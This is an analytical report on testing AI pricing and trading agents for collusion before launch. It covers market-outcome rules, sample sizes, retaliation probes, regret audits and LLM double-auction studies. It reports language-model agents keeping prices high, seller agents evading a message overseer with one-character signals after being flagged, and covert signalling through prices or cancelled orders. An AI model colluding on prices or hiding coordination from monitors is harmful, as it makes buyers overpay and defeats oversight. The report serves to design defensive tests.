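Keppo and colleagues count an outcome as collusive only if prices are both high and stable. A test for harm should drop the stability condition, because prices never stabilized in any of the 20 GPT runs, yet buyers overpaid in 18 of them.

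The limit for a single run is easier to judge as a price than as an index. In Lee's market, the collusion index is 0.3 when all four firms charge 1.48, about 12 per cent above the Nash price. The price index is 0.3 when they charge 1.55, or 16 per cent above. Lee's cut-off for a competitive run is a collusion index of 0.15, which corresponds to a price of 1.41, about 6 per cent above Nash. Keppo and colleagues tested whether their agents could find the Nash price when only one period counted, and the agents came within 5 per cent of it. A limit of 6 per cent therefore leaves a little room for ordinary error.

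A workable rule is to fail a run if its sales-weighted average price over the last 50 periods is more than 6 per cent above the Nash price. The agent passes if the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of runs would fail. The tester should apply the rule separately to each opponent pool, so that good results against fixed rules can't offset bad ones against copies of the agent.

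### How many runs are enough

Once a market has settled, each period mostly repeats the one before, so 20 runs with 50 measured periods each provide far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Lee split each run into 50-period blocks and found that differences between runs accounted for 75 to 99 per cent of the variation in the collusion index. Treating each run as one observation puts DeepSeek's average between 0.03 and 0.45, while treating all 1,000 periods as independent would narrow the range to roughly 0.21 to 0.27, entirely below 0.3. DeepSeek's first ten runs averaged 0.04 and the next ten 0.43, so it would have passed the first rule on the first ten and failed it on the next ten.

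An agent that passes every test run may still have a substantial failure rate. If a share f of all possible runs would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 20 runs, this chance is 5 per cent when f is 13.9 per cent, so a failure rate of about 14 per cent remains plausible. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives the number of clean runs needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than f. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation for tests with harmful prompts and finds that a limit of 1 per cent requires 299 trials.

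| Limit on the true failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Model calls | Runs needed with one failure | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 23,200 | 46 | 36,800 |
| 5% | 59 | 47,200 | 93 | 74,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 239,200 | 473 | 378,400 |

The table assumes four language models and 200 periods, or 800 calls per run. The 299 runs would take more calls than Lee's whole experiment but cost only about $140 with models as cheap as Lee's. The figures also assume that runs are independent and that the agent stays the same throughout. Lee couldn't rule out that a provider had changed a model between the two days of the experiment.

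*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, recommends adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. A tester can safely stop early to fail an agent, but adding runs to give a failing agent another chance raises the risk of passing a bad one, unless the tester has allowed for it in advance. Suppose the tester plans 59 runs, sees one failure, and adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the table. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 5 per cent now has two chances to pass, and will do so about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

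Choosing a better market can save more runs than a clever stopping rule. Kaur shows that a clean result is strong evidence only if harmful systems would usually have failed and harmless ones would usually have passed. If an opponent that opens at a high price raises a harmful agent's failure rate from 1 to 10 per cent, 29 clean runs against it are about as informative as 299 without it. But if harmless agents fail just as often against that opponent, the result doesn't help distinguish them from harmful ones.

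### Which agent raised the price?

Several agents produce a market's prices together, but the tester has to pass or fail just one of them. It can help to run a replacement comparison, in which the tester runs the market several times with the candidate and several times with a reference agent in its place, keeping everything else unchanged. The candidate's effect is the average price in the first set of runs minus the average price in the second.

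Researchers who train teams of agents use a similar measure, the difference reward. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) defines it as the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received if one agent had not acted, and credits the measure to Wolpert and Tumer (1999). *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent and keeps the others fixed.

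Removing a shop would change the market, since the Nash price depends on the number of shops, so another agent has to take its place. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that choosing a default for comparison can be a problem. A natural choice is a competitor that always charges the most profitable price given what its rivals charged last period. A tester who knows the demand formula can program this competitor without a language model.

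The table compares two simple candidates in the standard two-firm market, where the Nash price is 1.473. The leader always charges the monopoly price of 1.925. The follower charges whatever its rival charged last period. Each entry shows the average price customers pay once the market settles, with the candidate's effect in brackets.

| Opponent | With the reference competitor | With the leader | With the follower |
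|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | 1.473 | 1.730 (+0.257) | 1.473 (0) |
| Follower | 1.473 | 1.925 (+0.452) | Depends on opening prices |
| Leader | 1.730 | 1.925 (+0.195) | 1.925 (+0.195) |

The leader raises prices against every opponent. The follower is harmless against a competitor, but against a leader it does as much damage as a second leader would, because customers then have no cheaper seller. If the deployer is likely to face leaders, the follower should fail in that market. The test only has to establish whether buyers would be better off with another agent in its place, so the follower can fail even though matching a rival's price is normal business.

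The effects of replacing each agent don't add up to the total harm. When a leader meets a follower, the price is 0.452 above the Nash price. Replacing the leader lowers it by 0.452, and replacing the follower lowers it by 0.195. Either change would help, so the comparison can't divide blame or damages between the two firms. Methods that do divide a joint result, such as Shapley values, need runs with many combinations of agents.

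Lee's results allow a rough version of the comparison, replacing two firms at a time. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the average price was 1.82. Replacing the Gemini firms with DeepSeek lowered it to 1.51, which fits Gemini's role as leader. Replacing the DeepSeek firms with Claude instead raised it to 2.08, so by that comparison DeepSeek helps buyers.

Using a competitive market as the reference reverses the verdict on DeepSeek. If the Gemini firms stayed at 1.85, two firms that competed on price would charge about 1.42, and customers would pay 1.49 on average. The DeepSeek firms therefore raise the price by about 0.33 compared with real competition. The tester should set the reference before the first run, because a developer who could choose it could easily pick one that its agent would pass.

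Lee warns that a liability rule aimed at the firm that led prices up would fall on the firm that gained least, and a rule aimed at the biggest gainer would fall on a follower that never raised its price. A replacement comparison avoids both errors because it measures the effect on buyers rather than the firm's profit or which firm moved first.

When several firms use the candidate, the tester should replace all the copies together. Replacing one of four copies may barely change the price if the other three keep it high, so a test that replaces them one at a time could find that no copy is responsible.

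The comparison also needs more data than a pass-or-fail test. If the collusion index varies between runs as much as it did in Lee's DeepSeek market, 20 runs with each agent estimate the difference only to within about 0.26. Running each agent 100 times narrows the margin to about 0.12 but requires 140,000 calls, so it makes sense to run the comparison only for markets that have already failed the pass-or-fail test.

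### The cost of a wrong verdict

If a harmful agent passes, buyers bear the loss. In the four-shop market, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price costs the average customer 0.66 per period, while the four shops together gain 0.48. The remaining 0.18 is lost because some people stop buying.

If a harmless agent fails the test, the firm loses a useful tool, and its customers may lose too. *Protecting Consumers from High Prices Due to AI* calls for a remedy that preserves the gains from pricing software. Rules about methods can easily prohibit too much. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that banning all implicit exchange of information between algorithms could rule out some algorithms that find competitive prices. An outcome rule avoids this problem because it lets an agent monitor its rivals without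 limit if the market stays competitive.

An outcome rule can fail a good agent if the tester compares its prices with the wrong benchmark. Suppose four shops have been setting prices by hand at 1.20, below the Nash price of 1.331, because they don't know their customers well. New agents estimate demand correctly and move to 1.331. Customers pay 11 per cent more, but the shops are still competing, now with better information. The agents would fail a test against the old prices but pass one against the Nash price.

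A test can also give the wrong verdict by chance. The table compares four rules on two agents, one that fails in 1 per cent of runs, which is below the acceptable limit of 5 per cent, and one that fails in exactly 5 per cent.

| Rule for passing | Model calls | Chance that the 1% agent fails | Chance that the 5% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 20 runs | 16,000 | 18% | 36% |
| No failures in 59 runs | 47,200 | 45% | 5% |
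| At most one in 93 runs | 74,400 | 24% | 5% |
| At most three in 153 runs | 122,400 | 7% | 5% |

The 59-run rule protects buyers as well as the 153-run rule does, but it rejects nearly half of the good agents. With the cheapest models, the longer test's extra 75,200 calls would cost less than $50, so there is little reason to reject that many good agents. With expensive models, a developer might reasonably prefer the shorter test and accept the higher risk that a good agent fails.

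The risk grows again if the agent must pass against several opponent pools. With five pools and the 153-run rule, an agent that fails in 1 per cent of runs against each pool has about a 30 per cent chance of failing at least one test. The tester could repeat a narrowly failed test once, as long as the plan's calculated chance of a false pass includes the repeat.

Unlimited retries would undo the protection. A developer who submitted ten slightly reworded versions of an agent exactly at the limit would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The developer should have to disclose every attempt, and a resubmitted agent should face a stricter limit unless the developer can show what changed.

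## Pass or fail on the agent's strategy

An outcome rule can fail an agent because of its rivals' behaviour. The follower in the replacement comparison only copied its rival's last price, yet it failed when that rival was a leader. Harrington and others would instead judge the agent's own behaviour, and fail it if it punishes rivals for cutting their prices.

Judging an agent on its strategy seems fairer to developers, who control their agent but not the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) requires that a seller always be able to comply, whatever other sellers do. A strategy rule is also closer to competition law, which targets conduct rather than high prices. But a strategy includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so the tester has to create those situations or infer the strategy from prices.

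### Forcing a price cut

In a retaliation probe, the tester makes a rival cut its price and watches the candidate's response:

1. Let the market settle, then make two copies of it, including every agent's notes and price history.
2. In one copy, make a rival charge its most profitable one-period price. Leave the other copy alone.
3. Let the agents set all prices in both copies for several more periods.
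4. Check whether the candidate charges less in the copy with the cut, and whether it later returns to its old price.
5. Add up the rival's profit in both copies to see whether the cut paid.

The probe includes an untouched copy because the candidate might have lowered its price anyway. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes probes of this kind on language-model agents. The copies run for six periods and use the same random seeds, which reduces chance differences between them. In a four-firm market, such a probe takes about 48 model responses, compared with 800 for a full run.

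The paper counts a response as punishment only if the other firm's price falls significantly and the cut doesn't pay. If the price falls but the most profitable cut still pays, it calls the response weak. Suppose the candidate and a rival in the standard market both charge the monopoly price of 1.925. The rival cuts its price to 1.662 for one period, which earns it an extra 0.074, and then goes back to 1.925. The table shows how the result depends on what the candidate charges in the next period, assuming it then returns to 1.925 too.

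| Candidate's next price | Fall per unit of the rival's cut | Rival's total gain from the cut | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0 | 0.074 | No response |
| 1.875 | 0.19 | 0.049 | Weak response |
| 1.662 | 1.00 | −0.06 | Punishment |
| 1.473 (Nash) | 1.72 | −0.145 | Punishment |

The third row shows the follower, which copies the price cut one period late. This makes the cut unprofitable, so the follower fails this test too. The objection that the outcome rule is unfair to an agent that merely matches prices also applies to the probe.

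A competitive agent also lowers its price after a rival's cut, so the tester shouldn't fail an agent on the price drop alone. If the rival goes from 1.473 to 1.373, the candidate's most profitable price falls by about 0.04. When the rival goes back to 1.925, a colluding agent does too, but a competitive agent charges about 1.66 because that earns the most in that period.

A price war after a forced price cut doesn't prove that fear of punishment was holding prices up. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports tests of 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents that had trained together. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting level of 1.775. In 1,006 pairs, both agents later returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. By the usual reading, nearly all of these pairs were colluding, but in 1,023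 pairs at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy against the same partner. That count includes gains of any size, so the threat of punishment may have been nearly enough to deter some of these agents.

A tester can also force the rival to raise its price. According to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that Q-learning agents also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Punishing a rival for charging more does not help protect high prices, so an agent that does this may be reacting to any unfamiliar situation.

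### What a regression can show

An examiner without access to the agents can still look for retaliation in their past prices. Fish and colleagues did this for their two prompts, using periods 101 to 300 of each run to estimate how an agent's price depended on its own price and its rival's price in the previous period.

| Effect on this period's price | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
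| Rival's last price (standard error) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |
| Own last price (standard error) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |

When the rival's last price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 0.010 less. Because its price also depended on its own last price, the effect faded over several periods, to 0.005 and then 0.002. With the undercutting prompt, the first response was 0.002. Fish and colleagues say this is consistent with stronger rewards and punishments under the profit prompt, where prices were higher.

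The regression shows that agents with the profit prompt responded to each other. Demand and costs were constant in these runs, so a shared shock can't explain the pattern, as it could in data from real shops. The difference between the prompts, 0.081, is less certain. Its standard error is about 0.048 if the two estimates are independent, so it is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

A positive coefficient isn't by itself evidence of punishment. An agent that competed by always charging the most profitable price against its rival's last price would have a coefficient of about 0.4 in this market, several times larger than either estimate. The regression also treats price increases and cuts the same way, so it can't distinguish an agent that punishes cuts from one that follows its rival's increases. Fish and colleagues also acknowledge that price data don't reveal threats that were never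 carried out. Where the tester can run the agent, a forced price cut provides better evidence.

### Profit that a competitor would have taken

Measuring regret can help detect collusion without forcing either shop to change its price. Suppose Birch prices high for ten weeks. Alder earns 40 by also pricing high but could have earned 60 by undercutting, so its regret is 2 a week. If both shops had priced low, Alder would have earned 20, and its regret would be zero because switching to the high price would have halved its earnings.

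This calculation leaves out how Birch would have retaliated because a competing shop takes its rivals' current prices as given and picks the price that earns the most. If Alder keeps passing up an easy gain, something else is influencing its price, perhaps the fear of a price war.

The result depends on which changes to past prices the auditor considers. External regret compares the agent's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every period. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each price the agent charged, such as charging 1.70 whenever it had charged 1.90.

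Suppose Alder knows in advance which weeks will be quiet, with customers who will pay only the low price. Birch always prices high. Alder's possible profits are:

| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Busy week | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Alder charges the low price in five quiet weeks, earning 15, and the high price in five busy weeks, earning 25, for a total of 40. The best single price would have earned 30, so Alder has no external regret. But if it had charged the middle price every time it charged the high one, it would have earned 45, so its swap regret is 5 in total, or 0.5 a week. Alder earns so much from knowing which weeks are quiet that external regret doesn't show its failure to undercut Birch in the busy ones.

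Hartline and colleagues use a similar example to argue that an audit needs swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. More generally, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains, if every firm's swap regret approaches zero, the firms' prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by replacing any price it charges, even using what that price reveals about its rivals' prices. In the market with identical goods that Bichler and colleagues studied, each firm then earns at most the margin of one price step above cost. Low external regret doesn't guarantee this, because firms can have none and still charge high prices.

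Regret is a flawed test for high prices because low prices can also produce high regret. In the standard two-firm market, a firm at the monopoly price could gain 0.074 by undercutting its rival. The GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues told not to collude charged 1.044, and each could have gained 0.057 by charging more. A regret limit of 0.05 would fail both pairs, although the second charged barely more than cost. A tester who wants to protect buyers can count only the gains available from lowering prices, and report the gains available from raising them as poor performance.

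### Auditing a seller's records

A real auditor doesn't know what Alder would have sold at a price it didn't charge. The audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* estimates this from the seller's own records, without its rivals' prices or its source code:

1. In each period, the seller's software gives every allowed price some chance, draws one at random, and records the chances, the chosen price and the sales.
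2. The auditor estimates sales at each price by dividing actual sales by the chance of that price, and counts zero in periods when the seller charged something else. If a price has a 10 per cent chance and sells 6 units when charged, it counts as 60 units in one period out of ten. The average is 6, which is correct.
3. For every price, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added the most profit, and adds up these gains to get the swap regret.
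4. The auditor repeats this for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest regret.
5. The auditor adds a margin for error, which is larger if the seller rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target regret.

The fourth step gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. Hartline and colleagues call a seller "plausibly non-collusive" if its regret approaches zero for at least one cost in the plausible range. A seller can therefore pass even if it acts as though its costs were higher than they are or ignores useful information about demand. The researchers accept this because courts can't know what sellers are thinking in ordinary cases either.

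Their formula for a sufficient number of periods is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × P/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

where k is the number of allowed prices, P is the highest price, r is the target regret, α is the accepted chance of error and m is the smallest chance the seller gives any price. Suppose a shop has two prices, the higher of which is 1, and gives each at least a 10 per cent chance. With a target regret of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of error, about 2 million periods are enough. At one price a minute, that is nearly four years. With 15 prices and a minimum chance of 1 per cent each, the figure is 17 billion.

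This many periods is enough to guarantee accuracy even in the worst case, and an ordinary market might need far fewer. Even so, the method suits only sellers with very many transactions, and it requires them to experiment with prices. Hartline and colleagues show how to add random prices to any good algorithm at a small cost in profit, but a shop may have reasons to avoid certain prices, such as 3.00 when it could charge 2.99.

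The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues removes the need to try every price. It works because raising a price doesn't increase sales. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 1 has tried every allowed price except 1.50. It sells 30 units at 1.40 and 20 at 1.60, for a profit of 12 either way. The auditor assumes that the seller would have sold 30 units at 1.50, for a profit of 15, and so estimates its regret at 3. If it would really have sold 25 units, its true regret is only 0.5. The seller can accept the higher estimate or try 1.50 now and then to show that its regret is lower.

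The refinement doesn't solve the problem of unknown costs. One Q-learning seller's estimated regret was twice the threshold when calculated with its true cost, but only half the threshold when calculated with a cost three times as high.

Hartline and colleagues designed the audit for live sales, partly because they distrust simulated inputs. But regret is much easier to measure in a market test, because the tester sets the cost and knows the demand formula, and so doesn't have to estimate either. At the average prices in Lee's market with Gemini and DeepSeek, for instance, each Gemini firm could have gained 0.08 per period by cutting its price, and each DeepSeek firm 0.06. The tester can calculate regret in a run from a few hundred periods, and needs more runs only to learn how often regret is high.

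More runs are necessary because the audit evaluates a seller's conduct rather than its algorithm. A seller that decides whether to collude by tossing a coin will pass if the result is to compete. That may be fair when judging past conduct, but it is a poor basis for approving an agent that will toss the coin again and could then collude.

### Strategy graphs

A retaliation probe follows one path through an agent's strategy, but an auditor with access to a simple agent can map the whole strategy. Eschenbaum and Meylahn draw a point for each pair of prices that two firms might have charged last period, and an arrow from it to the pair they would charge next. Following the arrows from any point eventually leads to a price pair that repeats forever or to a cycle of pairs.

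With three possible prices, there are nine points. In a competitive market, all nine arrows can lead straight to the pair where both firms charge the low price. In a typical collusive market, both firms keep charging the high price once they reach it. The seven points other than the low-price and high-price pairs lead first to the low-price pair, which is the punishment, and only from there to the high-price pair.

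Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured this shape in five ways. They calculated how closely each measure tracks the collusion index in the 101 equilibria of the three-price market, in 1,800 runs of Q-learning with 15 prices, and in a set of 500 pairs of agents that had trained together and 500 pairs whose agents had trained with other partners.

| Measure | Competitive example | Collusive example | Correlation, equilibria | Correlation, Q-learning | Correlation, mixed partners |
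|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points whose path includes the busiest point before the end | 1 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Arrows into the final prices | 9 | 2 | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Average steps to the final prices | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Share of points that lead to the main end point | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Number of separate end points | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −0.13 | −0.48 |

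The first two measures work best. They need no data on costs, demand or even the level of prices, so they suit an authority that knows little about the market. But a correlation of 0.67 means that the measure accounts for only about 45 per cent of the variation in the collusion index. Among very impatient agents, which rarely colluded, the correlation for the first measure was 0.06.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the graph as a screen, not a finding of collusion. They offer no cut-off for failing an agent, and a bottleneck could have an innocent operational cause. The measures also miss permanent punishment, because the market never returns to the high price, although Eschenbaum and Meylahn's Q-learning agents rarely learned that strategy. The graph usually can't be built for language models, which have too many possible histories and may answer the same history with different prices.

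### High prices that nobody enforces

In the example based on work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, Birch draws its prices at random and never reacts, while Alder's learning algorithm settles just below the highest price customers will pay. A forced price cut would reveal no punishment. But swap regret does separate the two shops, because Alder is charging its most profitable price, while Birch earns 0.37 a week and could earn almost 1 by always charging slightly less than Alder.

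Hartline and colleagues reply to this work that their audit would catch the seller in Birch's position. Birch's agent should fail, because buyers still pay far more than they would under competition. It's true that Birch isn't giving up any profit, since if it undercut Alder every week, Alder's algorithm would learn to charge less and the gain would disappear. But a colluding shop gives the same reason for keeping its price high.

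Alder's agent is harder to judge. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that many common learning algorithms reach the competitive price in this market when they face each other. It seems wrong to reject such an algorithm in every market because one unusual rival can exploit it. A tester should fail it only for markets where rivals like Birch are likely.

Other agents charge high prices because they have learned badly. Suppose Alder and Birch run identical software, so they always try the same price in the same week. When both try the low price, each earns 2, and when both try the high price, each earns 4. Neither sees the 6 it could earn by undercutting the other, so both conclude that the high price is better. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues credit this explanation to Hansen and colleagues (2021), who studied identical algorithms with no randomness.

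It may also explain why the UCB algorithm kept prices high against a copy of itself in the experiments by Bichler and colleagues. Against most other learning algorithms, UCB ended up at competitive prices. UCB favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. It learns only from its own profit and has no strategy for punishing competitors.

Economists disagree about how much of the evidence on Q-learning is of this kind. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that seemingly collusive outcomes can come from poor exploration, meaning that the agents haven't tried enough alternatives. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the algorithms in that work had too little memory to make threats, and reached high prices only when their exploration was limited. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) re-examined the agents of Calvano and colleagues and concluded that the simulations "do not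 give sufficient evidence" that such agents systematically learn to collude (quoted in Hartline and colleagues).

Calvano and colleagues can cite the price wars that followed their forced price cuts. The results for the 1,024 pairs in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* partly support both sides. Price wars occurred almost every time, as Calvano and colleagues would expect, but nearly every pair still had a profitable way to deviate, which suggests that the agents hadn't finished learning. An agent can evidently retaliate even when it has learned poorly.

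The dispute matters less before launch than in court. Buyers can't count on firms to correct the problem, because two shops using UCB earn far more than they would under competition, and neither has an obvious reason to look for a fault. Hartline and colleagues are willing to fail agents that merely learn badly, because better algorithms are easy to obtain. That seems right for high prices, since the developer can add more random exploration and resubmit the agent. If prices then fall, poor exploration was probably the cause.

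### What each rule catches and misses

The table compares the verdicts, assuming that the tester knows the demand formula and counts only gains from lower prices as regret.

| Case | Market outcome | Retaliation probe | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep prices high by punishing cuts | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Agents would punish cuts from a high price, but have settled at the Nash price | Pass, unless some runs start from high prices | Pass, unless the probe starts from high prices | Pass, unless some runs start from high prices |
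| A learner faces a seller with random prices | Both fail | Both pass | Only the random seller fails |
| Two copies of UCB | Fail | Probably pass | Fail |
| A follower matches a leader at the monopoly price | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A competitive agent lowers its price after a rival's cut | Pass | Pass, if the tester also checks for a return to the high price | Pass |

The retaliation probe protects buyers the least of the three, because it passes agents that charge high prices without threats. Sivachandran and Paleja's measure of retaliation has the same gap. It is correctly zero for an agent that always charges the Nash price, but it is also zero for one that always charges the monopoly price. An agent's written reasoning isn't enough to decide the verdict either, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its prices.

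Swap regret agrees with the outcome rule in most of these cases, and testers can use it to identify which agent is passing up a chance to charge less. But calculating it exactly takes the same knowledge of costs and demand as calculating the Nash price, which removes one of the main advantages of a strategy rule. It is also less directly connected to harm. Four shops at the monopoly price of 2.054 have a regret of about 0.15 each, and four at 3.00 have a regret of about 0.5, but neither figure measures how much customers are overpaying.

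The market outcome should therefore decide whether an agent passes a pre-launch test. When a market fails, the tester can use regret to help decide which agent to examine, and a probe can show the developer whether to look for retaliation or a fault in learning. The tester should also probe agents that pass, starting from an invented history of high prices. An agent that punishes a price cut in this probe shouldn't fail automatically, because it may never reach such prices in use. It should instead face extra runs against rivals that start with high prices and lower them slowly, since they are the most likely to lead it to those prices.

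## Tests for trading agents

A shop that sells kettles gains from higher prices, but a trading agent can both buy and sell, so it can profit from prices that are too low as well as too high. Its orders also meet other traders' orders directly. In most financial markets, traders send bids (offers to buy) and asks (offers to sell) to an order book, a running list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. Fast trading programs respond to changes in the book within milliseconds, but a language model takes far longer, so a firm might use one to choose the strategy and leave individual orders to a faster program. In that case, the candidate agent includes both the model and the program.

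### A benchmark for each kind of harm

Trading agents can harm a market in ways other than collusion. They can widen the spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, which is what a trader loses by buying and immediately selling again. They can weaken price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price towards what the asset is worth. They can also set off a crash or manipulate prices, for example by spoofing, which means placing orders they plan to cancel so that other traders misjudge demand.

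| Harm | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The agents' average profit | One-period Nash profit and the highest joint profit, as in the collusion index |
| Missed trades | Share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve | 100 per cent, or the share that people achieve in the same market |
| Wide spreads | Average gap between the best bid and the best ask | The same market with a reference trader in the candidate's place |
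| Poor price discovery | Average distance between the price and the asset's true value | The distance when every trader maximises its one-period profit |
| Manipulation | The candidate's profit | Its profit when the tester repeats its orders without those it cancelled |
| Crash | Largest price fall without bad news, and the time to recover | The same run without the candidate |

In a simulation, the tester sets an asset's true value, which nobody knows at the time in a real market. The tester should interpret the manipulation measure carefully, because honest traders also cancel orders when the market moves. If the cancelled orders were profitable, the tester should look at them more closely before failing the agent.

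### A double auction with five traders

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Most stock exchanges work this way.

Suppose three buyers want one unit each and would pay at most $12, $10 and $7. Two sellers have one unit each, with costs of $5 and $8. At any price from $8 to $10, two buyers want to buy and both sellers want to sell, so supply equals demand. Below $8 the second seller drops out, and above $10 the second buyer does. The midpoint of this competitive price range is $9. The two trades create total gains of 12 + 10 − 5 − 8, or $9.

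The average price can match the competitive price even when the result is poor. Suppose the $7 buyer gets the cheaper seller's unit for $6.50, and the $12 buyer pays the other seller $11.50. The average is still $9, but the traders gain only $6 in total because the $7 buyer traded instead of the $10 buyer. Price dispersion, the typical distance from the competitive price as a percentage of that price, shows the problem. Here it is 2.50 ÷ 9, or 28 per cent.

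People do well in these markets even though each knows only their own cost or value. In a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, dispersion fell from 11.8 per cent in the first round to 3.5 per cent in the fifth. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026). Their market had 11 buyers, 11 sellers and a competitive price of $2.00, at which six trades would occur per round. They ran each model ten times. The table gives results for the fifth and last round.

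| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |

The GPT-5.4 agents mostly raised bids and lowered asks by a cent at a time and waited for the gap to close. Each round allowed only 300 turns, which was too few for many profitable trades to happen. Longer rounds might have helped, but a market works less well when it takes that long to reach its price.

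Struski and colleagues warn against reading high prices as collusion when agents can't reliably find the competitive price. With GPT-5.4 mini, the average price was highest in the first round, at $2.33, when the agents had no earlier rounds to react to. It then fell, which looks more like learning than collusion. Gemini's average rose from $1.94 to between $2.18 and $2.26 in later rounds, which is harder to interpret. A tester could run many single rounds, each with new agents that are told there will be no others. If prices are just as high, fear of later retaliation can't be the reason.

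### Sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) studied whether sellers collude more when they can message each other. Five buyers valued a lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80. Each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, so 150 trades were possible. In the main comparison, all the agents used GPT-4.1, and the sellers could message each other in ten sessions but not in another ten. The study also tried adding an overseer (a language model that read the sellers' messages) and a message from the chief executive demanding high margins.

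| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per trade. Buyers gained about $980 in total without the channel and $410 with it, and the estimate suggests that most of this difference came from fewer trades. Sellers also lost, because they held out for prices that buyers often refused. These figures are uncertain because profits varied widely between sessions. The price difference of $2.81 also falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level, judging by the published margins of error.

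Agrawal and colleagues use five identical buyers and five identical sellers, so supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. They treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price, but even $96 isn't clearly above the competitive level. Smith's design avoids this problem by giving traders different costs and values, so that supply equals demand only at $2.00.

The sellers' private reasoning is better evidence of collusion. A language model rated it without seeing the sellers' messages and found more attempts to coordinate when the channel was open. The evidence from the pressure condition is less clear. In that condition, the chief executive sent a message saying that management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades and would decommission agents with poor margins. This gave every seller a reason to hold out for a high price, whatever the others did.

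An informal experiment with 13 models gave buyers and sellers an optional chat channel without suggesting a use for it. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and o3, which was also one of the models tested, rated the logs for illegal conduct on a ten-point scale. The share of games rated 7 or higher ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. These ratings measure what the agents wrote rather than how much prices rose. When sellers couldn't write to each other, some made deals with buyers instead. One seller repeatedly agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so they were matched at 52.

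### Should a test include a channel?

The main runs should give agents the means of communication they will have in use. Competing traders rarely share a chat room, and Agrawal and colleagues themselves expected capable models to take the channel as a nudge towards collusion. An agent that fails only in runs with a channel may therefore behave well in use. But if the agent will have email, web access or any other tool that could reach a competitor, the tester should add runs with a channel, because the agent may use the tool in ways its owner didn't plan.

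Runs with and without a communication channel need different pass rules. The rule for runs without a channel can be based on the market outcome. When there is a channel, the agent should fail if it tries to agree on prices with a competitor, even if it doesn't succeed, because competition law applies to the agreement itself. A rule based on profit would have missed such attempts by the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' study, who earned less with the channel than without it.

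Monitoring the messages isn't enough. In the overseer condition, once the overseer gave the sellers' messages its highest rating for collusion, sellers could send at most five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Some then sent a tilde or a downward arrow, apparently to suggest holding or lowering prices. When sellers were under pressure to make a profit, the overseer made almost no difference to the average price.

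Agents can also signal without a message channel, by posting and cancelling orders at little cost or by using the last digits of a price as a code. If a market without messages fails the test, the tester can run it again with prices rounded to the nearest ten cents and a minimum time before cancellation. A large fall in the collusion index would suggest that the agents had been signalling. Small price changes alone are poor evidence of signalling, because a seller who wants the best ask at the least cost will naturally cut by a cent. Agrawal and colleagues count one-cent cuts in a stalled market as a possible signal, but in Struski and colleagues' market, such cuts made up more than 90 per cent of the improvements that GPT-5.4 mini sellers made to the best ask.

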